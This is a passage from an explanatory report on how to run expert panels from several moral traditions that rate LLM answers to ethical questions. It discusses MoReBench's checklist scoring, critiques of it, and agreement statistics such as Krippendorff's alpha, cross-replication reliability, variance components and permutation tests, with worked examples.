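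Panellists should rate several answers to each question. With only one, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects the question or the answer. The set should include opposite verdicts, with strong and weak arguments for each, even if the organisers have to request some of them specially. Otherwise the panel cannot show that it can credit good reasoning for a conclusion it rejects.

The organisers then hide the source of each answer by removing model names, phrases such as "as an AI" and distinctive formatting, because a panellist who recognises a company's product may rate the company rather than the answer.

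They should also match the outputs for length, preferably by asking the models for a set number of words. Cutting a long output afterwards could remove a sentence that a panellist would have credited. For the answers that human experts graded, *MoReBench* asked the models for about 500 words. For one version of its main results, *MoReBench* instead corrected for length afterwards, multiplying each model's average score by 1,000 and dividing by its average length in characters. Under that rule, an LLM that doubles its length must double its average score to keep the same corrected score, which is a harsh penalty for using the extra space to explain a second tradition.

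Before rating begins, panellists should practise on three or four outputs, and these ratings should not count. At least one output should argue well for a verdict they reject. Panellists can discuss what the items mean, such as whether "accurately" covers omissions. But the organisers shouldn't coach them towards a correct score, because getting a Kantian and a Confucian to give the same score for weighing would erase the difference the panel is meant to find.

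Panellists then rate without seeing anyone else's scores, and explain each score in two or three sentences that identify the passage behind it. These explanations matter most for items about quality. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters read 100 records of LLMs' reasoning. They agreed 94.9% of the time on whether the model had rechecked its judgement, and 89.5% on whether the recheck was strong or weak.

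The gap is wider on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.90 for whether the model had rechecked and 0.77 for how well it had done so. Neither rater represented a moral tradition, so we should expect panellists to agree less than this on quality.

Finally, the panellists read one another's reasons, discuss the outputs and rate them again. Discussion can correct mistakes. A Confucian who gave an output a 2 because she missed its paragraph on filial duty should be able to change her score. But she might also change it to a 5 because the other four panellists were confident and she was tired of arguing. So the organisers should keep the first-round scores, use them to measure agreement, and ask for a reason whenever someone changes a rating. They can then use the second-round scores to see which disagreements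 remain after everyone has read the same passages.

### How *MoReBench* scores reasoning

*MoReBench*, published in October 2025, replaces a single score for reasoning with a checklist for each scenario. In about 59% of the scenarios a person asks an AI for advice, and in the rest the AI has to act. The checklists contain 23,018 criteria in total. Most have between 20 and 25, and the longest has 49. Experts wrote the criteria, and 64% of them held doctorates. For each scenario, one expert drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them, and the research team made a final check.

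Each criterion carries a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), with no zero. An output earns credit by meeting a criterion with a positive weight or by avoiding one with a negative weight. The scoring rule that the paper describes comes to

*s* = 100 × Σ |*pⱼ*| *cⱼ* / Σ |*pⱼ*|,

where *pⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the output earns credit for it and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark score is the average over all scenarios.

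In one published example, a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness in the Himalayas, and the team's leader must decide whether to turn back and lose valuable research. The list has 18 criteria with positive weights, which add up to 45, and two with weights of −3, so the denominator is 51. An output would earn 3 points for explaining the choice between the research and Alex's safety, and lose 3 for recommending leaving Alex behind. A blank page would score 12 out of 100 because it would avoid both negative criteria.

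The same list shows why a panel can't assume a checklist is neutral between frames. None of the 20 criteria covers what Alex wants, which a Kantian might consider the first thing to find out, but separate criteria cover grant funding and the researchers' reputations. An output also loses 3 points if it claims one option is "universally the correct option". A panellist whose frame forbids risking a colleague's life for research would lose those points for stating her position plainly.

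The experts' instructions allow verdicts to affect the score more directly. The criteria fall into five groups: identifying considerations, clear process, logical process, helpful outcome and harmless outcome. Some "helpful outcome" criteria may specify the answer that the reasoning should reach, mostly where the AI has to act for itself. A panel that borrowed the checklist would have to move such criteria from the reasoning score to verdict acceptability.

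Under the instructions, reviewers must also remove criteria that assume claims "a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with". This protects outputs from being judged by one expert's pet theory, but it also excludes criteria based on claims that only a minority tradition accepts. A criterion about the daughter's duty to her father could be removed under this rule.

Two experts independently graded three LLMs' answers to 100 scenarios to test whether people could apply the criteria consistently. Their kappa was 0.75, which the paper calls excellent, but agreement doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones.

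An LLM then graded the outputs for the main results. In the paper's table, models satisfied 81.1% of the harmlessness criteria but only 47.9% of the logical process criteria. The figures in the paper's text are lower, at 77.5% and 41.5%, but harmlessness is still higher. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, since an output can satisfy a criterion that penalises something like "recommends leaving Alex behind" by saying nothing.

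These results also come from the models' thinking traces, which are either the working text a model produces before it answers or a summary of that text. Across models, trace scores correlated only moderately with final-answer scores (*r* = 0.47, after correcting for length). A panel should rate the final answer, because that is what the daughter would read.

### Do the criteria favour one verdict?

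The main evidence that *MoReBench* is neutral between conclusions is a comparison on 30 cases. One group wrote good arguments for randomly assigned conclusions, and another wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55, *p* = 0.56). The first group also wrote low- and medium-quality arguments, and the criteria separated all three levels.

The *p*-value means that if there were no real difference between the two sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large 56% of the time. It doesn't mean there is no difference. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.09 to +0.05, so the data are compatible with an advantage of nine points out of 100 for one set or five for the other. By comparison, the best and worst of the 13 LLMs that Zhu and Lazar scored against the same criteria were only 11.7 points apart. Halving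 the interval would take about 120 cases.

The random assignment creates a more serious problem, because it makes the matching averages weaker evidence of neutrality than they seem. If all 30 checklists favoured the more cautious option by 20 points, the first group would have argued for caution in about half of the cases and the second group in the other half. Their averages would still be nearly equal.

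A better test would compare the two arguments within each case and group the cases by the kind of conclusion, such as cautious or bold. The evaluators would decide beforehand how large a gap they could ignore, perhaps three points in either direction, and claim neutrality only if the whole confidence interval for the gap fell within that range.

The writers were also told not to follow any particular moral theory in their high-quality arguments, so the comparison can't show whether a good Kantian argument would score as well as a good utilitarian one, which is what a multi-tradition panel most needs to know.

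### Zhu and Lazar's reply

Zhu and Lazar (June 2026) argue that the low scores on *MoReBench* reflect how people wrote the criteria as well as how LLMs reason. They compared lists of considerations written by philosophers and by LLMs, counting the points each missed and having an LLM check how much of the philosophers' lists the LLMs' lists contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists contained 83.6% of the philosophers' content, GPT-5.4's 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's 89.0%. When the same three models wrote ordinary answers, they scored between 68 and 72 against the human criteria, so an LLM can evidently list considerations that it leaves out of an answer.

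This result is less impressive than it looks, because LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2%, even though its ordinary answers scored only 54.4. A test that places such a weak model within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6 may mostly measure how easily one long list of considerations overlaps with another.

Their second argument rests on the benchmark's generality rule, which requires criteria to fit most good answers, whatever line of argument they take. GPT-5.4 checked the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios, flagged 44% of the human criteria as breaking this rule, and proposed changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro to review. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three LLM judges that Zhu and Lazar compared on a sample of 100 scenarios. All three agreed that a criterion broke the rule in only 23.8% of cases, so the 44% figure depends heavily on the choice of judge. But every judge found more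 violations in the human criteria than in those written by any of the LLMs.

As a result, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and almost all of the rise came from the criteria that changed. For three of the strongest models, scores on those criteria rose from 58.5 to 96.3, while scores on the unchanged criteria stayed at about 87.

Some of the original wording was clearly a problem. In one scenario, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. GPT-5.4's answer failed the human-written criterion, which required it to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room would be "suitable and humane" for the dog. The same answer passed an LLM-written criterion that required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog. Across 5,181 such matched pairs, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the LLM version 89.4%.

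Other rewrites changed what the criterion tested. One criterion originally tested whether the output described the bad precedent a user would set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version tests whether the output addresses the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating. A rule utilitarian might think the precedent was the important point, but an output can now get full credit without mentioning it. A criterion that nearly every output passes also does little to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

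The rise means that when one or two experts write a checklist, nobody can fully separate the quality of the outputs from those experts' habits. It doesn't show that the original scores were 18.4 points too low, especially as LLMs both wrote and reviewed the replacements.

The generality rule is a problem for a panel with several frames. For example, the criterion "explains what the daughter owes her father because he is her father" breaks the rule because many good utilitarian answers would leave this out. A more general version, such as "considers family relationships", would let an LLM pass by briefly mentioning that families are important.

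Panellists can rate answers against two kinds of checklist. Experts from every tradition agree on a shared checklist, which covers points such as whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Each tradition also has its own checklist, which at least two of its experts draft independently before they compare drafts. The organisers then score a few answers with each expert's draft. If the best answer under one Confucian's draft is the worst under another's, the Confucian checklist isn't ready to use.

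### Five parts of moral competence

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five skills and asked raters which of two answers did better on each. The last column of this table is a prediction about a panel, and their experiments did not test it.

| Skill in Kilov and colleagues | Closest part of *MoReBench* | Likely to divide frames? |
|---|---|---|
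| Identifying the morally relevant features | Identifying | Yes, where only some frames treat a feature as relevant |
| Weighing their importance | Logical process | Yes, more than any other skill |
| Giving reasons why they matter | Logical process | Yes |
| Combining the reasons into a clear conclusion | Clear and logical process | Very little |
| Recognising what further information would help | Identifying, in part | Somewhat |

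The last skill gets much less attention in *MoReBench*, which mainly checks for unwarranted assumptions. That skill matters for the daughter's question because a good adviser might ask what the father wants before saying anything else. *MoReBench* scores the harmfulness of advice separately from the five skills.

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues compared answers from six LLMs with answers from members of the public on 12 short scenarios from published research. A separate group of 590 members of the public judged the answers in pairs. No LLM's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o's did better on four.

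The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details left in, and added answers from professional philosophers. This time, 586 raters judged three of the six LLMs significantly worse than members of the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped the furthest. Its estimated chance of beating a human answer on this skill fell from about 53% in the first experiment to 41% in the second.

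The comparison was slightly unfair to the LLMs, because the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each LLM's first answer. The second set of scenarios was new and had more irrelevant detail than the first, so the drop could have come from the extra detail or from the LLMs having seen the published scenarios in training. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

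It is still a good reason to write fresh questions for a panel and to include some details that may not matter. If a scenario mentions only the father's illness and the daughter's career, the writer has already picked out the relevant facts for the LLM. The LLM has to pick them out itself if the scenario also mentions her new kitchen, her brother in the next town and the father's dislike of hospitals.

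Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the five scores aren't independent. An answer that misses the brother can't weigh what he owes his father, so it may lose marks twice for one omission. On the form, panellists should rate how well the answer weighed the considerations it did identify, and record the missing brother only once.

The raters did not judge the philosophers' answers significantly better than the public's on any of the five skills. The philosophers may have reasoned no better about these cases, or they may have reasoned better in ways that lay raters couldn't recognise. Evaluators could test this by having a panel of moral philosophers rate the same answers with the writers' names removed.

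## How is agreement within a tradition told apart from divergence between traditions?

To tell whether two traditions rate answers differently, a panel's organisers need to compare agreement between the traditions with agreement within each one. Suppose Kantian and Confucian panellists have rated thirty answers, and a typical Kantian's scores correlate at only 0.27 with a typical Confucian's. (A correlation is 1 when two people's scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when they are unrelated.) If two Kantians' scores also correlate at only 0.27 with each other, the panellists disagree a lot, but their traditions may have nothing to do with it.

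### Agreement within a frame

A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does:

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ*, the observed disagreement, is the average disagreement between two panellists' ratings of the same answer. *Dₑ*, the expected disagreement, is the average disagreement between any two ratings, regardless of which answers they belong to. On a scale from 1 to 7, evaluators can square the difference between ratings, so that ratings of 2 and 3 give a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 2 and 6 give 16. As with kappa, 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict, and a negative value means less than chance would predict.

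The correction for chance can be large. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians of whether AI answers to medical questions met written criteria. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random to 77% of cases would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Alpha is therefore only about 1 − 0.220/0.354 = 0.38, even though the physicians agreed about 78% of the time.

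*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on agreement statistics in AI evaluation, reserves Cohen's kappa for two fixed raters who sort every item into categories. Alpha allows any number of raters and handles missing ratings, which a panel will have whenever somebody ticks "not applicable".

Journals have often expected an agreement score (alpha or kappa) of at least 0.6. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) call a fixed threshold unreasonable for subjective tasks with diverse raters. A low score could come from careless raters, vague instructions or a hard question, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Wong et al. suggest comparing it with the agreement a second group of raters reaches on the same items.

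### Agreement between frames

Their statistic for that comparison, cross-replication reliability, applies the same idea to pairs of raters from different groups. For groups *X* and *Y*,

κₓ(*X*, *Y*) = 1 − *dₒ*(*X*, *Y*) / *dₑ*(*X*, *Y*).

If *X* is the Kantians and *Y* the Confucians, each pair in *dₒ* contains one Kantian's and one Confucian's rating of the same answer. *dₑ* pairs every Kantian rating with every Confucian rating, whatever the answer, so neither term compares two Kantians or two Confucians.

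κₓ is hard to read alone, because people who disagree with their own group will usually disagree with outsiders too. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by the two groups' internal agreement:

normalised κₓ = κₓ(*X*, *Y*) / √(α*ₓ* × α*ᵧ*)

This figure estimates how closely the two groups' average scores would track each other if individual disagreement didn't blur them. (The formula works with any comparable measure of internal agreement, and the paper itself uses a form of Cohen's kappa.)

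Wong and colleagues tested the method on about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur said which emotions they saw in the same clips:

| Emotion | Cities compared | Agreement within each | Agreement between them | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
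| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Raters in Mexico City and raters in Kuala Lumpur agree very little with each other about either contentment or awe. Within each city, raters broadly agree about contentment, so the two cities seem to use the word for different faces. Raters hardly agree about awe even within each city, so there is little sign of a difference between the cities. The normalised figure for awe is also fragile because its denominator is only 0.12. A change of 0.04 in the agreement between cities would move the figure by about 0.33.

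*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses a Group Association Index, which divides the agreement among a group's members by the agreement between members and everyone else. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a higher index means that they agree more with each other.

A panel should also calculate agreement for each pair of traditions. If Confucians rate answers much as Catholics do but differently from utilitarians, comparing Confucians with all the other traditions combined would average the high agreement with the low.

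### Four patterns

| Within frames | Between frames | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The frames rate these answers alike |
| High | Low | The frames diverge |
| Low | Low | The panellists disagree for reasons unrelated to frame, or the rating item is unclear |
| Low | High | The frame's label joins people who don't belong together, or its panellists rate less consistently than the others |

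When agreement is low everywhere, the organisers should check the rating form before drawing conclusions about the traditions. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three annotators rated about 300 items on several seven-point scales. The consistency of a single annotator's ratings was 0.81 on the scale for "beliefs/judgments" but 0.16 on the scale for "human-world dependence". The same people rated the same items on both scales, so the second was probably harder to apply.

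In the last pattern, panellists agree more with outsiders than with members of their own tradition. Prabhakaran and colleagues read an index below 1 as a sign that a group contains subgroups that have more in common with outsiders than with each other. On a moral panel, one Confucian might rate answers as the Catholics do and another as the care ethicists do. The organisers would then have reason to split the Confucian seat.

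But an index below 1 can also appear when there are no subgroups. Suppose Kantians and Confucians respond to exactly the same qualities in an answer, but the Kantians apply the form carefully (alpha 0.90) and the Confucians haphazardly (alpha 0.10). Agreement between the frames would be about √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.30. The Confucians' index would be 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, even though they only need more practice with the form.

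### When the ratio misleads

Like any ratio, the Group Association Index is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. In the contentment ratings, agreement within Mexico City was 0.449 and agreement with Kuala Lumpur was −0.034, which gives an index of −13. An index below 1 would usually mean that people in Mexico City agreed more with people in Kuala Lumpur than with each other, but in fact they agreed more with each other. If a slightly different sample had put the agreement between the cities at +0.01, the index would have been 45.

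A small positive denominator can make the index high even when a group's members agree little with one another. The highest index in *GRASP*, 2.2, belongs to raters over 50 from the Sinosphere, a region centred on China. Their agreement with one another was only 0.14, but their agreement with everyone else was even lower, at 0.06. Young Western Europeans agreed with one another more (0.18) but had a lower index (1.4).

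The two parts of the ratio are also easy to mix up. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how raters judge AI-generated images, attributes one group's high index to relatively high disagreement with outsiders, but labels this as high cross-replication reliability and low reliability within the group. Both statistics measure agreement, so that combination would produce a low index. Panel organisers should print both agreement figures and the difference between them. For contentment in Mexico City, the difference is 0.48 and would barely change if agreement between cities moved from just below zero to just above it.

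### Splitting up the variance

Another way to separate divergence from noise is to ask how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. Statisticians call this generalisability theory. For a panel, a simple version is

rating = overall average + panellist's severity + answer + answer-by-frame + residual.

Severity is how harshly a panellist marks in general. The answer term is how good the whole panel tends to find an answer. The answer-by-frame term is how much better or worse panellists from a particular frame find it than the whole panel does. The residual is everything left over, including individual opinions and slips.

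The organisers should first remove differences in severity by subtracting each panellist's average from her ratings. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLMs can support language teaching, these differences accounted for 27–33% of the variance in ratings. Subtracting averages is only fair if every panellist rates the same answers, because someone who received the worst ones would otherwise look severe. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* describes this problem in clinical training, where each student had different raters, so the analysis couldn't separate a rater's general severity from her view of a particular student.

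Now take two imaginary panels with the following variances, in squared points on the rating scale:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Answer-by-frame | 0.60 | 0 |
| Residual | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Correlation within frames | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between frames | 0.27 | 0.27 |

On panel 1, two Kantians' ratings share both the answer term and the answer-by-frame term, so they correlate at (0.40 + 0.60)/1.50 = 0.67. A Kantian's and a Confucian's ratings share only the answer term, so they correlate at 0.40/1.50 = 0.27. On panel 2, where frames make no difference, both correlations are 0.40/1.50 = 0.27.

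An evaluator who compared only Kantians with Confucians would find a correlation of 0.27 on either panel. This figure reflects a real divergence between the traditions on panel 1 but noise on panel 2. Dividing the correlation between traditions by the correlation within them, much as Wong and colleagues do, gives 0.40 for panel 1 and 1.00 for panel 2.

The organisers can estimate these variances from mean squares, the averaged squared deviations that any analysis of variance produces. Suppose *F* frames with *n* panellists each rate every answer. Then

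answer-by-frame variance = (*MS* for answer-by-frame − *MS* residual) / *n*

answer variance = (*MS* for answer − *MS* for answer-by-frame) / (*F* × *n*).

If panel 1 had three frames of three, we would expect mean squares of about 5.90, 2.30 and 0.50. From these, the formulas recover (2.30 − 0.50)/3 = 0.60 and (5.90 − 2.30)/9 = 0.40. Estimates from real data will be less tidy and can even be slightly negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which applies the method to automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting negative estimates to zero.

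A panel's variance model needs a term for the answer being judged, because otherwise agreement about how answers differ is counted in the residual and can be mistaken for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in physicians' judgements to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to the residual, which they interpret as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus inconsistency from one occasion to the next. But their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes differences between answers that the physicians agreed about. An alpha of 0.38 implies that the physicians shared roughly 38% of the variance, and the criterion explains only 15.8%, so perhaps 20 percentage points of the residual are agreement.

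The choice of answers also affects the figures. If the organisers of panel 1 added some terrible answers and the answer variance rose from 0.40 to 1.40, the correlation would rise to 0.80 within frames and 0.56 between frames. The frames would seem to have moved closer together even though nobody had changed her standards. Organisers who want to compare two panels should give them the same answers.

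### How many frames, and how many panellists in each?

The same variances can help to plan a panel. Suppose the organisers can afford nine panellists and want the average rating of each answer to be as repeatable as possible. The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in those averages that comes from the answers themselves, rather than from which frames and panellists happened to be chosen:

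*G* = answer / (answer + answer-by-frame / *F* + residual / (*F* × *n*))

With panel 1's variances, the options are:

| Nine panellists as | Calculation | *G* | Can it separate frame from individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame of nine | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.056) | 0.38 | No |
| Three frames of three | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.056) | 0.61 | Yes |
| Nine frames of one | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.067 + 0.056) | 0.77 | No |

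Adding frames makes the average more repeatable because each new frame reduces the effect of the others' peculiarities, while adding a fourth Kantian only reduces the effect of the first three Kantians' peculiarities. With three frames of thirty experts each, the average's repeatability would reach only 0.66, at ten times the cost.

When a panel has nine frames with one expert in each, nobody can separate the only Confucian's view from her tradition's, so the answer-by-frame variance and the residual merge into a single figure of 1.10. Panel 2's variances would give exactly the same coefficient, 0.77, so a high coefficient from this design doesn't show whether the traditions diverge. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had a similar limit. Its design had one observation for each combination of conditions, so it could not separate the most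 complex interaction from error.

Even with three Confucians on the panel, the residual combines each panellist's settled opinion of an answer with her rating errors. The organisers could separate the two only by asking her to rate some answers again a few weeks later.

Each frame therefore needs at least two panellists, and three are much better. With two Confucians, for example, the organisers can see that they disagree but not which of them is unusual. For a panel of twelve, six frames of two would give a coefficient of 0.74 and four frames of three would give 0.68. The first arrangement is better for the panel's average, and the second is better for describing the views within any one tradition.

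All these coefficients assume that the frames on the panel are a sample from a wider set to which the organisers want to generalise. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats a set of conditions as random if researchers could exchange it for any other set of the same size. If the organisers want to describe only the three frames they chose, the frames are fixed. The organisers are then measuring an answer's combined rating under those three frames, and the coefficient becomes (0.40 + 0.20)/(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.056) = 0.92.

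The same ratings yield 0.61 or 0.92, depending on the claim. The organisers should say which claim they are making before they see the data, because they will be tempted to report 0.92. The lower figure can mislead too, because moral traditions aren't chosen at random. A panel of Kantians, utilitarians and contractualists could find very little divergence without showing how Hindu or Confucian panellists would rate the same answers.

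### Strict frames

Suppose a Kantian rates five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a Confucian rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings correlate perfectly because the order and the gaps are the same, but the Confucian's rating is always two points lower.

Alpha counts those two points as disagreement. The squared difference is 4 for every answer, so *Dₒ* is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the ten ratings is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67 = 0.40. κₓ also falls, to 0.50. If the organisers first subtracted each person's average from their ratings, every difference would disappear and both statistics would be 1.

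Alpha is the right measure when the score itself matters. If a developer will release only answers that score 5 or more, the Kantian would pass three of the five answers and the Confucian would pass one, so it would be wrong to report that they agree. A correlation is more useful when the question is which of two LLMs reasons better, because a panellist who marks every answer down by two points doesn't change the ranking. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* reports both kinds of statistic for its annotators, on the grounds that they complement each other.

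The generalisability coefficient has the same two versions. The one above ignores differences in severity, so it suits rankings, while the absolute version adds them to the error. If severity had a variance of 0.30 between frames and did not vary between panellists within a frame, the coefficient for three frames of three panellists each would fall from 0.61 to 0.53.

Strict scoring might also reflect a moral objection. The Confucian panellists, for example, might score every answer low because they think an LLM shouldn't advise anyone on what they owe their father. Subtracting the panellists' average would remove that objection from the results, so the organisers should publish each tradition's average alongside any statistic that subtracts it. The panellists' written reasons may show whether they object morally or just mark strictly.

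### Could chance have produced the pattern?

With only a few panellists in each frame, three Confucians might agree with one another by luck. A permutation test checks this by asking how often equally strong clustering would appear if the frame labels meant nothing:

1. Calculate a statistic from the real panel, such as the average correlation within frames minus the average correlation between frames.
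2. Shuffle the panellists among the frames, keeping the frames the same size. Each panellist keeps all her own ratings.
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat for other groupings.
4. Find the share of groupings, including the real one, that give a result at least as large. This is the *p*-value.

Shuffling whole panellists matters because one person's ratings are not independent of each other. If the organisers shuffled single ratings, they could mistake a panellist's personal habits for the effect of her tradition.

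The number of possible groupings limits how small *p* can be. PRIMER-e's *Monte Carlo P-values (Victorian avifauna)*, a guide for ecologists, gives the number for *a* groups of *n* as

(*an*)! / [*a*! (*n*!)*ᵃ*].

The formula divides by *a*! because it assumes that swapping the labels of whole groups, such as relabelling all the Kantians as Confucians and all the Confucians as Kantians, doesn't change the statistic.

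| Panel | Distinct groupings | Smallest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Nine frames of one | 1 | 1 |
| Two frames of three | 10 | 0.100 |
| Three frames of two | 15 | 0.067 |
| Three frames of three | 280 | 0.004 |
| Six frames of two | 10,395 | 0.0001 |

With three traditions and two panellists from each, the permutation test can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however sharply the traditions diverge. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because the test shuffles panellists, not answers. With three panellists from each tradition, the test can easily reach 0.05 for the panel as a whole, but a comparison of just the Kantians and the Confucians can't produce a *p*-value below 0.10. The PRIMER-e guide gives a similar example with birds at eight sites in four groups. The overall test has 105 possible groupings, but each comparison between two groups has only three, and the guide calls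 the resulting *p*-values "virtually meaningless". Organisers who want to compare two particular traditions need at least four panellists from each, which allows 35 groupings and a smallest possible *p*-value of 0.029.

For nine panellists, a computer can check all 280 groupings. For larger panels, evaluators usually take a random sample of shuffles, and Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that many researchers then calculate *p* incorrectly. If *b* of *m* shuffles match or beat the real result, they recommend the safe value (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) instead of *b*/*m*. The difference is small, but *b*/*m* can be zero, and a *p*-value of zero stays significant after any correction for running many tests. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a *p*-value of zero.

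Panel studies also involve many statistical tests. Five frames and four rating tasks make 20 tests, so at a significance threshold of 0.05 we should expect one false alarm by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues report results both with and without a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings.

A small *p*-value means that panellists in the same frame rate answers more alike than chance would predict. It doesn't show that their moral views are the reason. If all the Confucians work in Seoul and all the Kantians in Boston, the result could reflect a difference between Korean and American academics. Recruiting a Kantian or two in Seoul would help to separate the effect of moral tradition from that of location.

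### What *GRASP* found

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their framework to two existing datasets. In DICES-350, 104 people in the United States judged whether 350 conversations with a chatbot were safe. In D3, 4,309 people from eight world regions rated 4,554 social media posts for offensiveness, with about 24 ratings per post.

On the chatbot conversations, neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. White men had the highest index, at 1.26, and it was the only one for this dataset that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asian women had an index of 0.54. The uncorrected results need extra caution because the paper's *p*-value counts only the tail in which a result falls. Results in either direction can pass the 0.05 threshold, so about one in ten will do so by chance.

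On the social media posts, the region where people lived mattered more. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and all three survived the correction. These ratios make the effect look larger than it is, since North Americans agreed with one another at 0.143 and with everyone else at 0.110, a difference of 0.033. Most of the disagreement was between people from the same region.

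The choice of statistic also changed some results. White raters of the chatbot conversations had one of the lowest alphas of any racial group (0.145), yet they had the highest share of raters choosing their group's most popular label (74%). White men labelled conversations safe rather than unsafe by nearly three to one, so much of their agreement would be expected by chance. Three Kantians on a moral panel could similarly give every answer a 5 or a 6 and never be more than a point apart, but their alpha may be close to zero. The organisers should look at the spread of the scores before they call such a frame divided.

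All the groups in *GRASP* were demographic, and people of the same age or region don't necessarily share a moral view. Political groups are somewhat closer to moral traditions. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues applied the same measures to offensiveness ratings of 2,338 comments on American cable news videos in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024). The index was 1.19 for Democrats, 1.17 for Independents and 0.90 for Republicans. In a second dataset, of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, it was 1.10 for both Democrats and Independents and 0.78 for Republicans.

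In both datasets, Republicans agreed with one another no more than with everybody else. A party is a looser group than a moral tradition, since people can join it for unrelated reasons, and scholars who have studied the same texts may well agree more. But organisers who expect panellists within a frame to agree should run a small pilot first, with at least two panellists per frame.

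## What have expert panels shown about agreement in practice?

Experts who share a profession can still disagree widely about AI answers. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score the same 360 answers to messages about mental health. Agreement was low on everything they scored. The team concludes that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. The interviews give this some support, but one psychiatrist for each point of view isn't enough to establish it.

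### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

The Stanford-led team wrote the messages itself, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the sender described them. In one, the sender hints at a drinking problem by mentioning an "elaborate" after-work routine. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on other answers and discussing where their scores differed. Each then worked alone, without knowing which model had written an answer, and scored it from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors:

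| Factor | Single-rater reliability | Alpha | Average, Rater A | Average, Rater B | Average, Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
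| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Single-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. It was under 9% for the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly an answer explains the AI's limits and when to see a professional. By the guideline the team uses, anything below 40% is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability, but only to between 22% for boundaries and 56% for active listening.

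All three psychiatrists gave average harm scores of about 4 or higher, so most answers probably seemed similarly safe to them. Reliability falls when answers differ little, which may partly explain the low figures for harm.

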